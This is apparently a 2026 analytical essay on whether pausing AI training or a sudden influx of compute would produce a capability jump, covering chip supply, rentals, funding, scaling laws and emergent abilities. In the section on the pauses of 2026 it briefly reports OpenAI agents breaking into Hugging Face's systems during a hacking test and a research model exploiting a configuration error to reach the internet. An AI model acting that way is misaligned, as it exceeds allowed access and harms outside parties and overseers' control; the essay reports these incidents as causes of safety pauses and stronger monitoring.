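Cheaper chips alone would not let developers catch up much, however. The computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. After a two-year pause, a developer with the same budget could do a training run about twice as large, which equals only a little over three months of normal progress. After five years, the length of the ban that Heninger imagines, the run could be 5.4 times as large, which equals about eight months of progress. Most of the 16-fold increase in the earlier example would have to come from higher spending.

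Spending on AI chips could also grow during a pause, which would widen the gap between the compute a developer uses for its largest run and the compute it could buy. Suppose the largest run uses 1 percent of the world's AI compute and a cap stops it from growing. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the run uses only 0.16 percent after two years, and the room for expansion has grown about sixfold. By the same reasoning, a developer that scales up quickly now leaves less room for a sudden expansion later.

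A cap on the largest training runs is more likely than a ban on all AI research to leave unused compute. Under a cap, developers would still need chips for customers and experiments, so most demand would probably remain. A ban would reduce demand much more. Anthropic, for example, would have little reason to keep buying the roughly two-thirds of its compute that goes to training, research and internal use.

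The supply of chips can also change for reasons unrelated to a pause. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect data centers to grow more slowly because investors doubt that AI will earn enough. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Slower construction would leave less new compute for developers to use after a future pause.

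In the short term, weak demand could have the opposite effect, because it leaves more chips available to rent. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) describes Anthropic handing back chips and SpaceX cutting its rental price for one type of Nvidia chip by nearly 30 percent. By then, investors were worried about a surplus of chips, according to The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry*. A developer coming out of a pause in such a market could expand its computing capacity quickly without waiting for new data centers.

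### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Afterward, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first blocked its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer.

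OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, OpenAI itself said that the pause had not stopped all research.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models, and it lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer.

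OpenAI has not said whether it kept receiving chips during its pauses. If its stock of chips was growing fourfold a year, as in 2024 and 2025, it would have grown about 5 percent in two weeks and 4 percent in 11 days. Anthropic's compute spending rose steeply in the third quarter, although higher prices explain part of the increase. In September, shares of chip companies fell 6 percent in five days on fears of an AI slowdown, but the high price of computer memory, which reflects demand from new data centers, did not change, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*. This indirect evidence suggests that the companies that supply and rent chips carried on much as before.

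These pauses were too short to show which model is right. Two weeks of progress equals about 0.6 points on the ECI, and the uncertainty range around a single AI model's score can be ten times as wide. Scores for OpenAI's later models would look the same whether it caught up fully or stayed two weeks behind. A later model well above trend would not be evidence of overhang, because catching up after a pause of a few weeks can add only a few weeks of progress. For the same reason, catching up can't explain why progress at Anthropic had about doubled by November, as METR estimated.

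OpenAI resumed with stricter isolation of its test systems, less internet access and much more monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. If that raised the cost of a whole training run by 20 percent, the lost compute would set progress back nearly four weeks, longer than either pause. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the monitoring covers only part of a run. Still, the new restrictions fit Heninger's observation that restrictions rarely disappear completely. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, which suggests that it did not expect to make up all the lost time at once.

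### Overhang in the debate on pacing AI

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies and others signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter calling for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development. Overhang played a small part in the debate that followed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) does not include a surge at the end of a pause among its three basic objections to pausing: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too large to give up, and AI won't become powerful enough to need a pause.

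Some participants described an overhang without using the word. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued in favor of pacing. He said recent gains came mostly from longer post-training on older clusters, while clusters that would add many times more compute were under construction or about to open. If so, developers could make their training runs much larger, and Hammond therefore expected a dangerous acceleration without coordination.

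Opponents of a pause could argue that if training stopped just before the new clusters opened, the clusters would be ready for use when it resumed. Hammond's proposal partly avoids this problem, because he wanted pauses between successive improvements in capability instead of one long halt. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still faster than that of mid-2026. That would leave less compute unused than a full stop, because developers would keep enlarging their training runs. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the companies stop development altogether, which would make an overhang more likely.

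Proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, raised a similar worry. One option would let companies use only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist AI research. A reader objected that capabilities would build up in the meantime without real-world feedback on whether the systems behaved as intended. Unused models would build up under this rule, rather than unused chips, but only to a limited extent because each model becomes available for research once it is nine months old. If the rule ended suddenly, developers could at most switch to models nine months newer, a gain of about 11 points on the ECI at the recent pace. Under a fixed ceiling on training, by contrast, unused compute can keep growing for as long as the ceiling lasts.

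## How much compute could be added at short notice

A developer could expand suddenly after leaving a pause, receiving a windfall, renting a competitor's chips or becoming part of a government project. The first two premises of the argument for a jump assume that it could get a large amount of compute quickly. In 2026, the sources available quickly were small compared with developers' normal growth, and the large ones took a year or more.

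### Chips that serve customers

The quickest source of extra compute is the compute a developer already uses to serve customers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic uses to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A developer with such a system could probably reassign chips within days.

The possible gain in research compute is modest. Cutting off every user would have increased Anthropic's by about 50% in the first half of 2026 and doubled OpenAI's in 2025. Either company would have lost the revenue that pays for its chips. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about $10 billion on compute, so three months without customers would have cost it more than its compute did.

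Developers do limit their customers' usage on a smaller scale. In March 2026 some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Around the same time OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while use of its coding assistant surged. The chips freed by closing Sora may well have gone to serving other customers instead of training. Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that developers constantly trade off using compute for research against using it to serve customers, and that they seemed to prefer limiting usage to raising prices.

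### Renting a competitor's data center

Renting can be almost as quick if someone has a working data center to spare. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built in Memphis for its own models. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company promised more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month." Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using the chips by June 1, less than four weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI first estimated the data center's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and later lowered that to 276,000.

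Colossus 1 was a small addition for a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic's stock of compute quadrupled each year from 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had about 2.1 million by the end of May, and Colossus 1 added 13 percent to that. Growth at that rate would have added as much in about a month.

Anthropic also seems to have paid a lot for the speed. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. A year's rent at the full rate is $15 billion, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 cost to build. That works out to $6.20 an hour for each of 276,000 H100-equivalents, about three times the $2 that Denain and Wu used as a typical price. The real price was lower because the deal also covered part of a second data center, Colossus 2, but Epoch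 AI also suspects a large premium. Rental prices across the industry had risen by about 30 percent that year.

Rented compute is not always suitable for training. Anthropic wanted the Colossus 1 data center for its subscribers, and it raised several usage limits on the day the rental was announced. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok 3 model and reported jobs on more than 150,000 of the cluster's chips in early 2025, so Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes too far in claiming that the mixture of chips made the data center unusable for training Grok. A mixture of three chip types could still be less efficient for one huge run, in which faster chips wait for slower ones, than for many separate jobs. Anthropic may have gained some training compute indirectly if the rental freed better-matched chips elsewhere.

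The deal shifted existing compute from xAI to its competitor Anthropic, without adding to the world's total. Colossus 1 held about 45 percent of xAI's chips at the end of 2025, so the loss to xAI was large. xAI could spare the chips because it was already training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

A bigger rental from the same supplier is expected to take longer. Anthropic and SpaceX expanded their agreements several times, to about $3.1 billion a month. According to Tom's Hardware, full delivery is expected in December 2026, seven months after the first deal.

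Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which suggests how much the rental market could supply. At $2 to $6 an hour, that sum would have rented between 0.4 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. That would have been 13 to 40 percent of Anthropic's stock of compute in mid-August if it was growing fourfold a year. Much of the money may have gone toward renting Colossus, for which SpaceX charges $3.75 billion a quarter at the original rate.

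At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have rented at most all the AI compute it was not already using, about 10 million to 14 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of which were busy with other work. A developer could get a few hundred thousand by paying a high price, but a bid for several million would push prices up much further, and some of the chips would be committed under contracts that their owners could not break.

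### Merged developers and a national project

A merger or a government could put several developers' chips under one organization. Together, the five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The legal work could take months or years. Engineers would then have to make different kinds of chips in distant data centers work together, or divide the training between them.

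*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run the US government could carry out if it took over private AI compute and spent heavily on more. It concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be possible by the end of 2027. A congressional commission had recommended a program of this kind in November 2024.

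The estimate assumes the US government would spend $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of US economic output, the same share NASA received at the height of the Apollo program and twice the share the original Manhattan Project received at its peak. It also assumes that a fifth of the money would go to costs other than hardware, and that each dollar spent on hardware would buy 22 billion operations a second at first and 30 percent more each year. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

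Berg and Ho based their other estimate on Nvidia's sales. They added the AI hardware already in the United States to what American companies would buy if Nvidia's revenue stayed on trend, and got about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that a 100-day run on these chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilization and arithmetic from their first estimate, the figure would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to their main conclusion.

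They calculated that such a run would be about two years ahead of the trend. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The project's run would be 13 times larger, equal to another 1.9 years of growth. At fivefold growth, the lead would be 1.3 years.

Electricity was the main physical obstacle Berg and Ho considered. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act, which it invoked more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho thought the gas plants would cost only about $8 billion, leaving plenty of money to pay extra for speed.

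The 7.4 GW figure looks too low. It works out to about 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI needed roughly 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025. Berg and Ho assumed that chips would become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Two years of such progress would reduce OpenAI's figure to 0.56 kilowatts, or 15 GW for 27 million H100-equivalents. The planned gas plants could not supply that much, so the project would have to take power from other users or divide the run between sites.

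Private spending has also overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho imagined for their project. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, four times that budget. If OpenAI's stock of chips quadruples in both 2026 and 2027, the company will have about 28 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, as many as the project. Most of the project's remaining advantage would come from using all its chips for one training run, which developers normally don't do.

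Berg and Ho's more cautious estimate is easier to defend. They expected the largest project's compute to grow four to five times, about a year's worth of progress, if the government only combined the developers and the largest run kept its usual share of an organization's chips. They also gave reasons to doubt the larger figure. A government might start such a project only in a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips, and developers need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes.

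### New chips and the money to buy them

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, one of the largest orders any developer had announced. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025), the company expected the deal to bring it well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Anthropic needed about 3.6 million more H100-equivalents to quadruple its stock during 2026, which would be a normal year's growth. Even if all the chips were TPUv7s, the order would have supplied about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, less than two-thirds of that amount.

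Smaller orders arrive sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a developer buying tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year. Meta, for example, waited six months for an extra 10,000 chips in one research cluster. The buyer then has to install the chips, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually plans most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

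Chips that someone has bought but not yet switched on could come into use soonest. At the end of 2025, these amounted to roughly 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents. But their owners already had plans for them, so another developer could get them only by renting them or persuading the owners to sell.

Companies can raise money much faster. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and announced on November 20 that the share sale was complete (Anthropic, 2026). Observer reported that the sale and a private placement with seven technology companies came to $107.3 billion at the offer price. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $119.5 billion. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest.

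Colossus 1 cost about $47,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Anthropic's new money would buy 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the company's computing capacity grew fourfold a year from the end of 2025, it had reached about 4.2 million H100-equivalents by late November. The purchase would then increase it by 59 percent, which equals four months of growth at that rate. This assumes that finished data centers were available to buy.

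At Anthropic's usual lead time, the compute bought with this money would come online between November 2027 and May 2028. By then, better chips might let the same sum buy 3.3 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents. But if Anthropic's stock kept quadrupling each year, it would have reached 17 million to 34 million, so the purchase would add only 11 to 19 percent, or four to seven weeks of growth. Much of the money will also pay for growth that Anthropic has already arranged, since $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year.

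Anthropic had plenty of money before the sale. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But in the next quarter it had to buy expensive short-term computing capacity. It told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute," according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

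Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure. That will take time. For example, UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that deliveries under the $63 billion Broadcom deal will not begin until 2027.

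Five of the seven companies in the private placement make chips or memory (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC), and the other two, Google and Microsoft, rent out computing capacity. Their shares in Anthropic give them a reason to put its orders first. That could speed up Anthropic's deliveries by delaying other buyers', but it would not increase the number of chips factories can make this year.

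### Data centers, power and chip factories

The more compute a developer wants, the further back in the supply chain it has to go. Epoch AI gives these approximate lead times for different sizes of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
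| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although it also considers an addition of only four months plausible. These are rough judgments from a handful of projects, and individual projects vary widely. The cloud company Crusoe planned to bring a site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW two years after construction started. Meta's Hyperion data center, planned for more than 1.5 GW, was likely to take four to five years. xAI built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was hundreds of times larger than the rentals in the table but still took less than a month, because the site was already built.

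Long lead times make sudden increases in compute harder, but they need not slow growth that developers plan in advance, since a company can order the next data center before the last one opens. If two developers have equal compute today and one decides to have ten times as much in two years, it would still fall behind the other if the other grows fourfold a year, because fourfold growth gives 16 times as much over two years.

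Chip factories limit the supply for everyone. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on more capacity, and its customers still wanted more. Heim told Scientific American that a factory running at less than about 80 percent of capacity could ruin its owner, so TSMC doesn't build for the highest forecasts and refuses when a customer asks for 100 times as many chips.

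A working AI chip also needs memory and packaging. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base so that data can move quickly between them. If memory or packaging capacity is short, extra processors cannot become extra AI chips. Memory was scarce in 2026, and Heim said memory makers lacked the clean rooms (dust-free factory halls) to produce more. The few companies able to build them were fully booked.

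Electricity supply is also slow to expand. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and manufacturers of gas turbines hesitate to expand because demand had been flat for a decade before AI companies began ordering them. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about slow grid connections, permits and lawsuits, as well as shortages of chips and data center equipment. The slowest requirement determines when a data center opens, however much the developer pays for the others.

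A single developer can't expect to get everything the supply chain produces. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that one company could obtain 10 to 40 percent of the chips available for training. OpenAI used 11 to 15 percent of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, so reaching 40 percent would only have roughly tripled its share. The same analysis estimates that the 1 to 5 GW sites companies were discussing for 2030 would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

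### Converting an influx into years of trend

A developer's gain becomes easier to judge when expressed as the time that ordinary growth would need to produce it:

years of trend = log(compute after ÷ compute before) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If OpenAI had received every operating AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, its stock would have grown roughly ninefold, from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to about 16 million. That equals about a year and a half of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. The table applies the same calculation to the other sources, using Anthropic's assumed fourfold growth since 2025 where the date matters.

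| Source of compute | Compute multiplied by | Delay | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves all serving chips to research | 1.5 (research only) | Probably days | 3.5 months |
| OpenAI does the same, from an even split | 2 (research only) | Probably days | 6 months |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 | 1.13 | Under 4 weeks | 1 month |
| Anthropic spends its share sale on new capacity | 1.11–1.19 | 12–18 months | 1–1.5 months |
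| OpenAI absorbs the other four leading developers | 3.5 | Unknown | 11 months |
| OpenAI gets the world's whole operating stock | 7–9 | None (hypothetical) | 17–19 months |

The smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in its study of technology was equal to ten years of progress at the trend rate. A jump of that size would require 4¹⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. For OpenAI, that would have meant 1.8 trillion H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $30,000 each, they would cost several hundred years of the world's economic output.

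These numbers fall quickly if the extra compute arrives later. If OpenAI received the same 14 million extra H100-equivalents 18 months later, its stock would already have grown eightfold, and the addition would equal only six months of growth. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so even the immediate ninefold increase equals less than eleven months of growth in effective compute.

The conversion can also understate an influx, because one training run normally uses only part of a developer's chips. GPT-4.5 probably used a tenth to a quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A developer that put all its chips into one run would need them for only a few months, and would keep the trained model after a rental ended or the chips returned to their usual uses.

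In an extreme case that combines both effects, all 16 million H100-equivalents would have worked on a single run for 90 days. At 25 percent utilization, they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 60 times as much as Grok 4's training. That equals almost three years of growth at fourfold per year, or about two and a half years after subtracting the time since Grok 4 came out. The owners of nearly every AI data center in the world would have had to give up their other work for three months, and engineers would have had to coordinate many different kinds of chips without having practiced at anything close to that scale.

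## What a large step in compute does to capability

Extra compute causes a jump only if it raises capability far above its trend. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training grows. How lower error translates into useful ability is much less clear, but a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute offer a rough check.

### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with one formula:

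L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the model trains on more text.

The published values for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again. The original team had averaged errors instead of adding them, which made its fitting program stop too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The corrected version is:

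L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits additional compute optimally between a larger model and more text, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.178 here. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss, since 10^−0.178 is 0.66. Under the original fit, it removes 30 percent.

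Hoffmann's team tested its scaling law by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. With ten times the compute, a model of about 228 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion tokens would reach 1.921. That would cut the reducible part by a third but the total loss by less than 3 percent.

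Estimates of the returns to compute differ partly because people define error differently. Ord's figure of a million times more compute to halve the error matches a law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. That law has no constant term for unavoidable loss, so its error includes that loss. Under the corrected law, halving only the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

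The exponent also varies between experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and cite another team's values of 0.092 to 0.106. With exponents this size, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss. Differences in the text and in how it is split into tokens may explain part of the gap. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training setup and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

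The largest models in the original experiments used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 used around 10,000 times as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text, but this doesn't show that the law can predict the loss of a far larger model. In tests reported by *Skaling* (2026) on four sets of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. The paper's own formula did much better on one set but only about 6 percent better on another. A developer can therefore predict the loss fairly well when it enlarges its training runs tenfold, but much less reliably when it enlarges them a thousandfold.

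### What a tenfold step is worth in capability

Customers and governments care about what a model can do, not about its loss. One way to connect compute with ability is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families suit this well because Meta trained every model within each family on about the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

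The table combines these comparisons with two from OpenAI, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI.

| Comparison | Compute multiplied by | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 9 | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (versions of June 2023) | 10–32 (effective) | 9.0 | 6–9 |
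| GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.5 | 4–20 | 8.3 | 6–14 |

A tenfold increase in compute raised the score by somewhere between 5 and 15 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain equals four to thirteen months of progress at that rate. The range fits the earlier estimate that a tenfold increase in chips equals about eleven months of growth in effective compute.

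These numbers are rough, because the uncertainty range for a single model's score often spans four to ten points. The Llama comparisons understate the gain from increasing model size and training text together, since Meta enlarged the model without adding text. The OpenAI comparisons may overstate the gain from compute, because GPT-4.5 also had newer methods than GPT-4o.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that ten times the effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession, while also making it 1.25 times as fast and allowing three times as many copies. In a profession of two million people, one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the ranking to about 300,000th place.

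The estimate is based partly on exam scores. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations above GPT-3.5 on the American law school admission test but only 0.5 above it on the SAT, a college entrance exam. In competitive programming, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Redwood Research describes the estimate as speculative, with "huge error bars." It puts a normal year's growth in effective compute at 15-fold, so a tenfold step would equal about ten months of normal growth.

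### Smooth improvement that looks sudden

Some abilities rise much faster than these averages suggest. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model completes each with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, so the model succeeds half the time on tasks of this length:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, that length doubles to about 138 steps, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of only half a percentage point.

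Nobody has established how reliability depends on loss. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, the corrected scaling law would give these results for a model that starts at 99 percent:

| Training compute | Failure rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 10× | 0.66% | 104 | 4% |
| 100× | 0.44% | 157 | 11% |
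| 1,000× | 0.29% | 237 | 23% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lets the model manage tasks 50% longer. On the 500-step task, the first tenfold increase raises the success rate fivefold, from a level most users would regard as complete failure. Anyone who tested only that task would see almost no success and then rapid improvement, although the failure rate per step fell by a third each time.

This pattern was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities." *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their accuracy rose sharply.

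Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rises came mostly from the choice of measure. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. Under that rule, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time succeeds 3 percent of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time succeeds 59 percent of the time. When Schaeffer and his coauthors gave partial credit, arithmetic scores rose smoothly as models got larger.

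Their reply explains why the curves look sudden, but the sudden gains still matter. A customer who needs the correct sum gains nothing from four correct digits. An influx could make AI much more useful for a particular job even if broad measures of capability rose by only a few months' worth of progress. Without the influx, the same job would still become possible once ordinary growth brought the same reliability.

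Real tasks differ from the formula because their steps are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed, then asked them to carry out a long series of simple steps. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy fell over the series, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Making the models larger did not remove this effect of earlier mistakes, but letting them reason before each answer did. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed much more often than pⁿ.

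Reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason in this way, follows a different curve from pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study it. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then a ceiling. In a simple version of their formula, the share of the possible gain that a model has achieved is

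1 ÷ (1 + M/C)

where C is the compute used and M is the amount at which the model is halfway to the ceiling. A developer that goes from a tenth of M to M raises its share from 9 to 50 percent. The next tenfold step takes it to 91 percent, and the one after that adds only 8 points more. The value of an influx would depend heavily on where the developer was on the curve when the compute arrived.

The largest run in that study used about 100,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips provides in one hour, so the curve may look different at the leading developers' scale. Their models have improved quickly since they began using reinforcement learning heavily. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering.

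### A trillion times more compute

The best-known argument that compute alone could transform AI is a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), with memory and connections to match. Developers that used 10²³ FLOP on a system in reality could then use 10³⁵. He asks whether they would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

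Kokotajlo describes five projects that such developers could attempt:

- They could enlarge AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, to the size of a human brain and train it on tens of thousands of games and the whole internet.
- They could train a successor to GPT-3 with 10¹⁷ parameters, then organize many copies of it into something like a bureaucracy that divides up tasks and checks the results.
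- They could simulate the evolution of intelligent creatures in a virtual world.
- They could design machines by testing huge numbers of variations in detailed simulations.
- They could simulate a network of realistic neurons, based on a rough scan of a brain, and adjust it until it learned to do something useful.

Kokotajlo gives a 90 percent chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI, and says he would give 99 percent if he ignored other people's views. A well-known forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra implied only about 50 percent. Kokotajlo calculated that raising this to 80 percent would make the model's median date about ten years earlier, around 2040 instead of 2050.

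Kokotajlo's case is strongest for the language model, because scaling laws can at least be used to predict its loss. By the corrected formula, a model with 10¹⁷ parameters trained on 10¹⁷ tokens would have about 1 percent of GPT-3's reducible loss. Its total loss would be only 9 percent lower than GPT-3's, and no experiment shows what practical effect the last part of that improvement would have. Kokotajlo later acknowledged that the laws might break down, and gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that progress would level off within the first six orders of magnitude.

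Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the simulated brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a similar search for a working worm brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or $3 of compute. Shah asked why nobody had made the method work for worms if it works for people. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because evolution could specify each of their neurons individually, while a human brain has to rely on general rules. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. Neither had studied the worm research closely enough to settle the matter, but Shah's point is a good reason to doubt that compute can replace knowledge of how a brain works.

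A reviewer objected more broadly that most of the projects specify how much compute they would use without showing what it would achieve. For instance, searching for the best bureaucracy of language models was already possible on a smaller scale with GPT-3, and if the idea were as powerful as Kokotajlo suggests, a small version should have shown some promise. In some fields, engineers also lack the experimental data needed to make their simulations accurate, and faster computers don't supply it.

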